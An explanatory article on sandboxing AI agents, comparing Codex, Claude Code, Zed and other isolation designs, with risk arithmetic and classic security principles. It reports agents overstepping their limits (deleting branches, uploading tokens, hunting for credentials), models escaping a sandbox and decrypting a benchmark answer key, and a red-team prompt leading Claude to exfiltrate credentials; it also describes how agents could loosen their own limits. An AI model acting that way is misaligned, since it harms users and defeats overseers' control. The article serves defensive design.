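# Sandboxing AI agents and the trade-off between restriction and autonomy

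## What sandboxes, permissions and autonomy mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task by taking actions through tools, such as running commands or sending requests, and reading the results. A sandbox is an execution environment that limits which files, networks, processes and credentials a program can reach, whatever the program does. A permission is a rule that allows an action, blocks it, or requires approval first. Autonomy is how much the agent may do without a person approving or directing each step.

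Anyone who deploys an agent has to settle all of these together, and they conflict. An agent with no access can't do any damage, but it can't do much work either. Developers have quickly moved towards giving agents more access. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service, but that its developers now use Claude with that much access every day.

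### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent through a harness, the ordinary software around the model that passes it instructions, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness runs the tool call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message. One request from the user can set off hundreds of tool calls.

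The model doesn't act on the machine directly. *Coding agent fundamentals*, a 2026 set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, points out that nothing changes on disk until the harness runs the tool. Software or a person can therefore step in between the request and the action. The prompt keeps growing because each new query includes the earlier messages and tool outputs, at least until the harness condenses them. A sentence in a file that the agent opened early on can still affect what it does much later, because the prompt contains both the user's instructions and text from strangers that the agent has read.

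With a coding agent like Codex, the model runs in the provider's data centre and the harness runs on the user's own computer. Operating systems grant access by user account, so a program that a person starts runs as that person, and so does every program it starts. The agent therefore gets the user's access without anyone deciding to grant it. Wiesen, an OpenAI engineer, writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* (May 2026) that Codex by default "can do everything the user can do". In an example from *Coding agent fundamentals*, a two-line request to fix a bug and run the checks starts six further processes, all with the user's ordinary permissions.

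In a sandbox, the operating system starts each command with reduced rights, and anything that command starts has the same reduced rights. Wiesen says that Codex by default lets the agent read almost any file, write only inside the project folder, and use the internet only if the user allows it. However, Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only the command-line tool that comes with Codex, and that tools the user adds from elsewhere must enforce their own limits.

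*Permissions and sandboxing*, from the same Texas course, distinguishes what an agent can access from when it must ask, and warns that a rule about tool calls does not restrict the processes that a permitted call starts. For example, a rule can bar the agent's file-reading tool from a folder of keys, but a test script that the agent may run can still open that folder. Stopping the script requires a sandbox, which the slides list as off by default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

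An agent can therefore be more restricted and more autonomous at the same time. Anthropic publishes a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can run unattended, with nobody approving each action. The container, an isolated set of processes that shares the host machine's kernel (the core of its operating system), limits what the agent can reach.

### A failing test in a private repository

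Take an engineer whose company keeps its code in a private repository on GitHub, a service that hosts code along with its history of changes. An automated test has started to fail. The engineer starts an agent on a work laptop and asks it to fix the test and open a pull request, a proposed change for others to review. The agent runs the test, reads the error, searches the code, edits a file or two and runs the test again. Then it saves the change on a branch, a separate line of development, pushes the branch to GitHub and opens the pull request. Programming work hardly gets more routine, and this is the access it takes:

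| Access | Why the task needs it | What the agent could do if something went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read the repository | To find the cause of the failure | Copy private code, or passwords left in it, to a place where outsiders can see them |
| Write to the working copy | To make the fix | Add a security hole, delete unsaved work, or weaken the test until it passes |
| Run commands | To run the test and the build tools | Anything the engineer's account can do, including in folders unrelated to the project |
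| Reach the internet | To query the model and download packages the code depends on | Send code or keys to a stranger's server, or install a malicious package |
| Hold a GitHub credential | To push the branch and open the pull request | Overwrite colleagues' branches, or change other repositories that the credential opens |

The possible damage in the last row depends on the credential. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a "fine-grained" token can be limited to a single repository. For this task it needs write access to the repository's contents and pull requests, and to its workflows (scripts that GitHub runs automatically) only if the agent has to edit them. A "classic" token gives access to every repository in the organizations that the engineer has access to, as well as the engineer's personal repositories. A mistake that would destroy one branch with a fine-grained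 token can therefore affect the whole company's code with a classic one. GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens but lists tasks they don't yet support, such as contributing to public repositories where the user is not a member, so an engineer may already have a classic token on the laptop for other work.

Without a sandbox, the agent also has access to much that the task doesn't require, such as keys to the company's cloud servers, other projects, and the browser's saved logins.

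GitHub sells an agent for jobs like this one, Copilot cloud agent, and gives it far less access. According to GitHub's guide to the agent's risks, it can push to only one branch and cannot approve or merge its own pull request. Its internet access is restricted, workflows don't run by default until a person approves them, and the engineer who asked for the change cannot approve it. The agent may still write bad code, and GitHub relies on automated scans and a human reviewer to catch it.

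### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic sorts the dangers into user misuse, model misbehaviour and outside attack. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), divides model misbehaviour into narrower categories, and together the two lists give five sources of harm.

User misuse occurs when a person directs the agent to do something harmful, through malice or carelessness. It can be as minor as telling the agent to bypass a check the user finds annoying, and an engineer who wants a test to pass by any means is close to doing this.

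An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect, for example by taking a shared branch for its own or a shared resource for a test copy.

Overeager actions are harmful steps that an agent takes in an honest attempt to finish the task, but that go beyond what the user authorized. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such cases. One agent deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to alter the structure of a live database. An agent that hit a login error searched for other credentials when it should have asked. The same could happen on the repository task if the push failed and the agent found a second token on the disk that worked. Such actions are hard to catch because the agent's reasoning shows no hostility and looks like competent problem-solving.

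A model with misaligned goals pursues its own goals instead of the user's. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it evaluates every model for it. Misalignment can be hard to distinguish from overeagerness, because someone who sees only the action cannot easily tell whether it served the user's goal or the model's. Two months later Anthropic reported that Claude models had "helpfully" (the quotation marks are Anthropic's) escaped a sandbox to complete a task and, in another case, had recognized the benchmark they were taking and decrypted its answer key.

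In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text that redirects an agent to the attacker's goals. The text can be in material the agent reads or in a prompt someone is tricked into running. In the repository task, it could be in a comment on the bug report or in a package's documentation, so the attacker doesn't need access to the laptop. GitHub filters hidden text, which human readers would miss, out of issues and comments before its agent sees them, but this doesn't remove visible injections.

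Only some defences work regardless of what caused a harmful action. If the cloud key never enters the sandbox, the agent cannot leak it, no matter who or what prompted the attempt. But a reviewer who compares each action with the user's request will find no mismatch when the request itself is the problem.

### Risk as probability times damage

Anthropic splits the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. If each possible failure *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and damage *d*ᵢ, the expected loss is

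R = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

Containment lowers the damage terms, *d*, while training the model and reviewing its actions lower the probabilities, *p*. The blast radius is the most damage an agent could do with the access it has, which is the largest *d* in the list, however small its *p*.

The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic for one run of the repository task. In this example, containment means that the token can push to only one branch and the cloud key stays outside the sandbox. This cuts the damage from an overwritten branch to $200 and from a leak to $50,000. Review means a check that stops four out of five failures.

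| Failure | Chance per run | Damage | Expected loss | With containment | With review | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty fix goes into the product | 1 in 100 | $500 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| The agent overwrites a branch | 1 in 1,000 | $5,000 | $5.00 | $0.20 | $1.00 | $0.04 |
| Data leaks to an outsider | 1 in 100,000 | $2,000,000 | $20.00 | $0.50 | $4.00 | $0.10 |
| Total | | | $30.00 | $5.70 | $6.00 | $1.14 |

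Containment and review have nearly equal totals, but they expose the company to different risks. If it runs the task a million times a year with review alone, it should expect two leaks of $2 million each. With containment alone, it should expect ten leaks of $50,000 each. A small firm might survive all ten of these smaller leaks but not even one $2 million leak. Containment doesn't prevent the faulty fix, because the task is to write code and no sandbox can take that ability away. The faulty fix therefore makes up $5.00 of the $5.70 that remains once the agent is in a sandbox.

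The probabilities are the least reliable part of any such calculation. Anderson (2020), in *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of his textbook, reserves the word "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can quantify the risk, and a rare leak from a new kind of software is probably one of them. When an attacker is involved, the probability also changes, because the attacker looks for whatever the defender overlooked. Damage is easier to bound, because someone can list what a token gives access to.

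The calculation also leaves out the value of the work. Anthropic argues that safeguards and training have steadily made failures less likely, while the damage a failure could do (its "blast radius") grows with an agent's capability and access. That is a useful description. Anthropic also argues that the benefits of agents have grown enough to strongly favour using them, provided the products can be made safe. Anthropic sells agents, so readers may want to discount that judgement a little.

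### Confinement and least privilege

The problem of running untrusted programs is much older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives data to a service that someone else wrote. Access controls can limit the service to the data it needs, but the service may still leak that data to its owner. Lampson observed that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves no evidence.

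Some of the escape routes Lampson listed are obvious, such as a file that the owner reads later. Others are odd, such as a service encoding information in its bill, which the owner has to see, or varying its load on the machine so that another program can read a message from the changes in speed. He called the last kind a covert channel, because nobody meant it to carry information. Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would prevent all leaks, but he judged that rule "quite impractical". He settled for requiring that any program a confined program calls be either confined too or trusted. He also allowed that a customer might save money by limiting the rate of a covert leak and accepting what still gets out.

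In the repository task, the pull request poses the same problem as the bill. The agent has to send it to people outside the sandbox to read, and it can include information that shouldn't leave. Total isolation would prevent that leak, but it would also stop the agent from submitting the pull request.

Two years after Lampson's paper, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles that security engineers still cite. One is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that this primarily "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". They also wanted systems to check every access and to deny anything not explicitly permitted, an approach engineers now call an allowlist. Mistakes in an allowlist are easier to catch because they usually block something and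 people complain, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, often without anyone noticing.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to agents almost part for part. The model corresponds to an untrusted user, the harness to the kernel, and tools to the functions programs use to request services from the kernel. The analogy is a good one, but least privilege assumes that somebody can say in advance what the job needs. Wiesen rejected one of Windows's built-in sandboxes because it suits applications whose access needs are known beforehand, while a coding agent may turn out to need any build tool or package manager. The failing test might need a one-line edit, or it might lead to a dependency that nobody had thought of.

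### Trusted and trustworthy

Lampson's looser rule depends on the word "trusted". The customer has to trust the supervisor, the part of the system that runs the other programs, because it cannot itself be confined, but Lampson added that writing a *trustworthy* one is hard. Anderson sharpens the distinction with a definition from the US National Security Agency (NSA). A trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. An NSA employee who sells secret keys to a foreign diplomat is trusted but not trustworthy.

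On a laptop with no sandbox, then, the agent is a trusted component, even if the engineer has no confidence in it. It is trustworthy if it behaves as it should even when nothing forces it to. Sandboxing moves much of this trust from the model to the sandbox, the harness and the operating system, which people can inspect and test in ways they cannot yet inspect a model. The engineer still depends on the agent as much as before for whatever stays inside the boundary, including the code it writes.

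### Four answers

People who build and study agents disagree about where safety should mainly come from. Some favor hard limits that hold whatever the agent tries and keep the worst-case damage small. Others assume that planted text will sometimes deceive the model, and design the system so that a deceived model still cannot carry out the attacker's plan. A third group would have a person or an action classifier (a model that judges each proposed tool call and allows or blocks it) review each action before it runs. A fourth would build trust in the agent itself, by training and testing it until it behaves well in situations that no limit or reviewer covers.

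Few people hold only one of these views. Anthropic combines limits, review and training, and advises designing the limits first. But a product still needs a default. In March 2026, Claude Code asked the user by default before it ran commands or changed files. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reported that from 14 August new sessions on most plans would start in auto mode, where a classifier handles those approvals instead. Users on those plans who never open the settings would move to auto mode without choosing it.

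## The case for limits enforced from outside the agent

The main argument for hard limits is that they hold whether a harmful action comes from a careless user, a mistaken model or an attacker. In an internal security exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt that looked like routine instructions. Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs of the prompt. The model's own defences didn't help because the instruction came from the user, and Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the leak. A file limit could have kept the credentials out of reach, or egress control, which limits where a sandboxed program can send data, could have blocked the transfer.

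In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a paper about agents that manage clusters of computers, Podala Narasimha (2026) makes it a design rule that "the model is not a security boundary". Podala Narasimha assumes that an attacker has already deceived the agent and controls every tool call, and accepts only safeguards that still work in that case. Someone who designs this way doesn't need to know how often an attacker can fool the model. The paper has no measurements, though, so it supports the reasoning but not any figure for how well such systems perform.

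The operating system has to enforce the limits because the harness can't control the programs that a permitted tool call starts. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, writes in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026) that attackers often exploit this by reaching a restricted tool through a permitted one.

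An agent can work without interruption inside limits enforced from outside it. OpenAI argues in *Sandbox*, part of its Codex documentation, that users can let a sandboxed agent edit the project and run routine commands without asking, because they no longer rely on the agent's intentions alone. Anthropic reports in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The argument holds only if the sandbox covers the process that would do the harm and the user can accept losing whatever is inside.

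### One command inside a sandbox

Suppose the agent in the repository example asks to run the project's tests, and the harness is Codex on a Linux laptop. Codex starts bubblewrap, a small program that builds a restricted environment and runs the tests inside it. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, reproduces typical instructions that Codex gives to bubblewrap. They make the whole disk read-only, then the project folder writable, then the .git folder inside it read-only again. Git, the program that tracks changes to code, keeps the repository's history and settings in that folder. The tests also get their own list of processes, so they can't see or stop the engineer's other programs. If Codex quits unexpectedly, everything in the sandbox stops too.

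The tests can now read the source code and write their results. If a test tries to delete a folder elsewhere on the disk, it gets an error.

A program has to make a system call to the kernel to use the disk or the network, for example to open a file or connect to a server. On Linux, a feature called seccomp attaches a filter to a process, and the kernel runs this filter at every system call. According to *Sandbox execution*, an unsigned online guide, Codex uses seccomp to block the calls that open network connections. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) described an earlier version of Codex as using seccomp with Landlock, a part of the Linux kernel that allows or blocks file access by path. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the default on Linux is now bubblewrap with seccomp, while on macOS Codex uses Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox.

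The test command starts a test runner, which may start a compiler, a database and a dozen scripts. Each of these child processes inherits the same view of the disk and the same filter, and can remove neither. The limits therefore apply without the engineer or the agent having to identify which scripts the tests will run.

Suppose an agent's tests fail because a package is missing. Codex's sandbox has no network access by default, so the agent has to ask before it downloads anything. Claude Code's sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes traffic on. The proxy checks each requested site against an allowlist and prompts the user about new ones. Because it runs outside the sandbox, commands inside can't change its rules.

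A proxy only works as a limit if programs can't bypass it. Some systems only set a variable that points programs to the proxy, which any program can ignore. A real sandbox also blocks all other routes to the network. Zed's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for a code editor with its own agent, warns that SSH clients and other programs that ignore the proxy settings may not work even after the user approves a site. That is annoying, but a limit should block connections that bypass the proxy.

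Even so, a program might get past the proxy to sites that are not on the list. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a May 2026 version of the Claude Code documentation, the proxy relies on the hostname that the program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Allowing a broad domain such as github.com can also let data leak out. Companies that need more protection can install a proxy that decrypts and examines the traffic.

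Finally, the agent has to push its fix to GitHub, which requires a credential. In Claude Code on the web, which runs in Anthropic's cloud, a second proxy holds the real GitHub token outside the sandbox. Git signs in to this proxy from inside the sandbox with a limited credential. The proxy checks the credential and the contents of the request, including whether the push goes to the permitted branch, then attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub. A deceived agent therefore has no GitHub token to leak and can't push to the main branch. In Codex's cloud version, OpenAI instead makes secrets available during setup, when Codex installs packages, and removes them before the agent starts.

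This last step is harder to protect on the laptop. Saving a commit writes to the .git folder, which is read-only in the sandbox, so the agent has to ask to commit outside it, where a push would normally use the engineer's own token. The read-only rule is sensible because git can run scripts from that folder, and would later run them with the engineer's full access. But the rule also means that the sandbox doesn't restrict the agent when it handles the most powerful credential in the task.

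### Why file and network limits depend on each other

Anthropic argues that a sandbox must limit both network and file access because neither limit is enough alone. Without network limits, a compromised agent can read the engineer's SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and send them to a stranger. Without file limits, it can gain network access by altering a file that a program outside the sandbox will later run.

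The default settings rely more on network limits than on file limits. Codex, Claude Code and Zed all let sandboxed commands read most of the disk, including any keys the user hasn't blocked, so only the network limit stops a command from sending those keys out. NVIDIA's red team treats egress control and a ban on writing outside the project as mandatory, but only recommends blocking reads outside it. That seems reasonable as long as the network is closed. Once the user approves a few sites, it matters much more which files the agent can read.

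The red team's third mandatory control bars agents from changing configuration files, even inside the project and even with the user's approval. Agents load some of these files at startup and may run commands from them outside the sandbox, so an agent that can edit its own configuration can loosen its own limits.

Claude Code lets users turn off the file limits and keep the network limits. Anthropic warns in its current documentation that a sandboxed command could then write startup files or settings that widen its access on the next run, and recommends the option only for workloads the user trusts not to do this. Claude Code ignores the option when it appears in a project's own settings, so a downloaded repository can't turn off the file limits.

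Programs on the same machine can also communicate through local connections called Unix sockets, which can let a sandboxed command reach outside the sandbox without touching a protected file or the internet. A command that can reach the socket of Docker, a program that manages containers, effectively controls the host. Zed blocks Unix sockets. On Linux, Claude Code needs an optional seccomp filter to block them.

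### From process sandboxes to separate machines

Isolation technologies differ mainly in how much code the agent's commands share with the rest of the machine. A flaw in the shared code can let a command out, so that code is a trusted component. Seatbelt, bubblewrap, Landlock, seccomp and containers all rely on the host's kernel. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the host.

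| Technology | How it separates commands from the machine | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt | The macOS kernel checks each access against a profile | Comes with macOS and checks writes as they happen | Works only on macOS |
| bubblewrap | Gives a command its own view of files, processes and the network | Starts quickly and needs no administrator rights | Fixes its rules at launch, so it can miss sensitive files that appear later |
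| Landlock | The Linux kernel allows or blocks file access by path | A process can't lift the limits once they apply | Codex needed seccomp as well, to block the network |
| seccomp | The Linux kernel filters system calls | Can remove a whole ability, such as opening connections | Too coarse to allow one website and block another |
| Container | Has its own files and processes but uses the host's kernel | Can hold the whole agent, including its harness | One flaw in the kernel can be enough for an escape |
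| gVisor | A substitute kernel handles a container's system calls | Exposes less of the host's kernel | Slows programs that make many system calls |
| Full virtual machine | Has its own kernel, under a hypervisor | Separates the agent from the host's kernel | Takes more time to start and more effort to set up |
| Firecracker | Runs a small virtual machine with minimal hypervisor software | Gives similar separation with less code to trust | Needs hardware virtualization, which some servers don't offer |
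| Guillotine | Puts the model on separate processor cores, with physical off-switches | Aims to contain a model that studies its own sandbox | Exists only as a proposal and needs new chips |

Podala Narasimha considers an ordinary container too weak for code that an agent has just written, and recommends gVisor or Kata Containers, which runs each group of containers in a light virtual machine. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* likewise advises developers to run agent workloads in isolated computing environments such as virtual machines, and to separate users who must not share data. A fresh sandbox for every session is practical only if it is available quickly, so some systems keep a pool of them ready.

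For an unattended agent, a container around the whole process may well be safer than a stricter sandbox around only its shell commands. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, but not the agent's own file tools, hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points) or MCP servers (separate programs that give an agent extra tools). Anthropic says the built-in sandbox alone is not enough for unattended work and recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or a standalone version of the sandbox.

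Nesting one sandbox in another can also weaken the inner one. Bubblewrap often can't create its separate environment inside a container, so Claude Code offers a weaker mode for this case. OpenAI suggests letting the container provide the isolation and turning off Codex's sandbox inside it, but warns that a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including the Codex credentials.

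*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) describes a hypervisor designed to confine a model that could threaten humanity and that examines its sandbox for a way out. An ordinary hypervisor shares processors and memory with the programs it confines, so traces in the shared hardware can reveal what the hypervisor is doing. Guillotine runs the model on its own processor cores, which have no connection to the hypervisor's memory. Everything the model receives or sends passes through channels that the hypervisor can read, change or close. The hypervisor can also pause the model and inspect its memory.

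Guillotine has six levels of isolation. At the first, the model works normally under supervision. The second restricts its inputs and outputs, and the third cuts all its channels but keeps it running so that people can examine it. The fourth cuts the machine's power and disconnects its cables. The fifth damages the cables, so that someone has to replace them by hand, and the sixth destroys the hardware by fire, flood or other means. Any three of the seven administrators can tighten the isolation, but loosening it takes five, in case the model has manipulated some of them. If the control console and the hypervisor lose contact, the system goes offline.

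Mickens and colleagues acknowledge that their discussion is speculative. Their design depends on a detector that recognizes dangerous behaviour, but they treat that detector as a black box, which leaves a very hard part of the problem open. Unlike the other technologies in the table, Guillotine confines the model itself. Bubblewrap or a virtual machine on a laptop confines the agent's commands, while the model runs in the provider's data centre.

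### Anthropic's three patterns

In May 2026, Anthropic described three ways of containing its agents, one for each of its main products. The chat service claude.ai runs code in a temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with files that last for one session. The user's computer is not at risk, but Claude can't work on the files there. Most of the security work for this product went into protecting Anthropic's systems and isolating customers from each other.

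Claude Code runs on the user's machine, and at launch it could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users soon paid less attention to these requests, so Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox and kept human approval for exceptions. This suits developers, who can usually read a shell command and judge what it will do. But a process outside the sandbox still decides whether each command runs inside it, and a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user can lead to the wrong decision.

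Claude Cowork is an agent for general office work, and many of its users can't be expected to judge a shell command. Anthropic therefore put it in a full virtual machine on the user's computer. On the disk, the machine can access only the folder the user selects and Claude's configuration folder. Users can make a folder read-only, allow changes, or allow changes but not deletions. Their credentials stay in the host's password store, and the virtual machine gets a limited token for each session.

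Anthropic's rule is "Match isolation strength to the user's capacity for oversight." It considers mistakes in either direction a failure, since a tight boundary frustrates experts and a loose one leaves non-experts approving things they don't understand. The rule is sensible, but it concerns what users are able to judge rather than what they actually check, and a developer who can understand every command may still stop reading them after dozens of approvals.

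Cowork's design also became less strict after people used it. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so no process outside could grant an exception. But Cowork didn't work at all when the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent loop to the host and kept only code execution inside. It says this had little effect on security because the virtual machine still limits the code. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some need to reach other programs on the computer. That looks like a bigger concession, since those servers now run like any other software the user installs.

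Isolation also created a problem for companies, because the security software that monitors employees' computers can't track activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Codex and Zed compared

Codex and Zed's agent use the same operating-system features on macOS and Linux, and their defaults are similar. They differ more in how they handle exceptions.

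| | Codex | Zed's agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the sandbox covers | Commands the agent runs, and their child processes | The terminal tool and the tool that fetches web pages |
| Where commands can write | The project and temporary folders | The project and a temporary location |
| What stays read-only in the project | Git's folder and folders with agent settings | Git's data, even if the user approves wider write access |
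| Network access | Off, until the user approves a command or changes the settings | Off, until the user approves certain sites or the whole internet |
| Windows | Has its own Windows sandbox, or uses the Linux one | Works only inside Windows' Linux subsystem |
| If bubblewrap is missing on Linux | Shows a warning and tries a bundled substitute | May run the command without a sandbox and show a warning |

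Zed controls network access more precisely by default. A user can approve one site for one action, for the rest of the conversation, or permanently. Codex also has a domain allowlist, but it is off by default, so if a user turns on network access and forgets the allowlist, commands can connect to anything on the public internet. OpenAI is stricter with its own engineers. According to its *Running Codex safely*, they have to use the sandbox, and unfamiliar domains require approval.

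Codex also limits what the agent reads. By default, its web search returns pages from an index that OpenAI maintains, which reduces the agent's exposure to text that an attacker has just planted on a live page. Codex recommends automatic editing only for folders under version control and uses more cautious settings at the start elsewhere. Newer versions add permission profiles, which are named policies that combine file and network rules. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes them as a way to apply least privilege.

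Zed's developers aim for their sandbox to withstand a motivated attacker who controls every file in the project, but they acknowledge that other parts of the editor run outside it. These include the language servers that analyse code as the user types, and some of these execute code from the project. The agent can therefore write something harmless-looking inside the sandbox that another program later runs outside it. Zed recommends reading the changes before committing them. The same gap exists in any tool that lets an agent edit code on a developer's own machine, because the developer will eventually run that code.

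### Scoring a sandbox

"Sandboxed" can describe anything from a read-only folder to a separate computer. In March 2026 a developer who writes as georgebuilds published a scheme for telling these apart. georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, divides sandboxing into seven layers and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4:

- 0 means no enforcement.
- 1 means that the confined process can get around the limit, for example by ignoring a proxy setting.
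- 2 means that separate software enforces the limit, though an operator can reconfigure it.
- 3 means that the kernel enforces it and nobody can loosen it during the session.
- 4 means that the resource simply isn't there, as when a sandbox has no network device or a token stays outside.

A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely an operator can adjust each limit. *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* then converts the strength scores into a verdict on each of seven threats. It counts data theft as addressed if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. It counts sandbox escape as addressed if compute isolation scores at least 3 and resource limits at least 2.

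Claude Code on a laptop is a good example. The first column of scores below is for its default settings, under which Claude may ask to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. The taxonomy caps a layer at 1 if it has any such escape hatch. The middle column shows the scores georgebuilds published, which fit only Claude Code's strict mode, where this option is removed. The last column adds Claude Code's newer credential rules, which can hide key files and secret variables from commands, and a Firecracker virtual machine in which everything runs. The virtual machine comes from E2B, a cloud service that the taxonomy also scores. When products are combined, the taxonomy takes the higher score at each layer.

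| Layer | Retry outside allowed | Strict mode | Strict mode, credential rules and Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Resource limits | none | none | 4 |
| Files | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Network | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Credentials | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Control of actions | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Logging | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Threats fully addressed | 0 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

One setting changes the result from none of the threats to four. This is partly because the rule is harsh. A retry normally needs approval from the user or a classifier, but human approval of actions doesn't count under the taxonomy. Still, the change is a useful warning against judging a sandbox by its technology alone. georgebuilds makes a related point about a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, which the post calls the most common setup. The agent can't escape from the machine, but it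 can still send the credentials anywhere.

A full score doesn't make the repository task safe either, because the thresholds only measure whether a mechanism exists, not how well it is configured. An agent with a "classic" GitHub token and permission to reach GitHub could still overwrite colleagues' branches. The rule for combining products can also overstate protection, because an outer sandbox can weaken one running inside it.

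The scores are provisional. They cover 26 products, and georgebuilds labelled the first version as pending community review. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* (October 2026), the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, notes that nearly all the scores come from documentation rather than hands-on tests. The article adds that no layer covers what happens after containment fails, such as replacing stolen credentials, and that the logging score doesn't account for how quickly an alert reaches a person. The project includes a program that tests a sandbox from the inside, so users can check the scores.

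### Snapshots and rollback

Another way to limit damage is to make it reversible. A snapshot is a saved copy of a folder or a whole virtual machine at one moment, and rollback means returning to it. Copying everything would be slow, so many systems use copy-on-write, which keeps the original files read-only and stores changed versions in a separate layer. The files look writable to the agent, and the user can undo its work by discarding the layer. This arrangement scores a 4 for the file boundary in the taxonomy.

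Git already makes much of an agent's work on code reversible. In the repository example, the engineer can reverse any change to committed files as long as the history survives, which is another reason to keep the .git folder read-only. Git doesn't protect uncommitted work. OpenAI's advice to allow automatic editing only under version control makes sense because the agent can have more freedom where mistakes are easy to reverse. Cowork's option to allow changes but not deletions gives weaker protection, because an agent that can't delete a file may still be able to overwrite its contents.

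Rollback can only undo changes inside the sandbox. The taxonomy has separate scores for local and remote destruction because restoring a virtual machine doesn't bring back a cloud database that the agent deleted over the internet. If the agent overwrites a branch on GitHub, a colleague with an older copy can probably restore it. If it publishes a faulty package, the company can withdraw the package but can't remove it from computers that have already installed it. Nobody can take back a sent email or make an outsider forget a customer list. A company can cancel a stolen key, but only after someone notices the theft.

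Podala Narasimha recommends that agents submit changes as pull requests wherever possible, so that every change is reviewed, recorded and reversible. One of the paper's sample policies blocks an agent from deleting a running service, with an instruction to open a pull request instead. This extends rollback beyond the sandbox, but changes have to wait for a reviewer.

A snapshot also preserves whatever was there when the system made it. If an agent planted a harmful script on Monday, Tuesday's snapshot will contain it, and files in a shared project folder can remain after the sandbox is deleted. NVIDIA's red team similarly recommends clearing out old sandboxes because code and secrets accumulate in them. In the invented figures for the repository task, rollback could reduce the $5,000 cost of an overwritten branch to a few minutes' work, but the leak would still cost $2 million.

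## The case for systems that stay safe when the model is deceived

A sandbox can keep an agent away from everything the task doesn't need, but the agent in the repository example still has to read private code and push a branch. A comment planted in the bug report could trick it into misusing both abilities. Some designers therefore plan for the model being deceived by controlling which data and access it can use when that happens.

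Advocates of these systems expect deception because models can't reliably tell which parts of a prompt to obey. Pirch and colleagues tested four general-purpose personal agents and found that all put trusted and untrusted data into a shared context. Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich who works on defences, says in Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* that models have become quite a bit better at separating instructions from data but are still "very, very far from being reliable".

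A filter that catches most planted text doesn't fix this, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt gets through with probability *q*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Vendors advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks, which Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls a failing grade for web security. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is above 99%. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which real ones aren't, but an attacker can also learn from failures. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, cite a 2025 study that bypassed a combination of two training-based defences every time, and twelve other defences with similar ease.

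### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example of a deceived program, a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, which turned source code into runnable software, could write debugging information to any file the user named. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own folder, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same folder. When a user named the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

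The compiler's code had been correct when its programmers wrote it. The problem arose because the compiler acted with authority from two sources, the user and the company, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. Hardy considered having the compiler check for the billing file's name, but the folder held other sensitive files too. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. By then the rule for when a program could open a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

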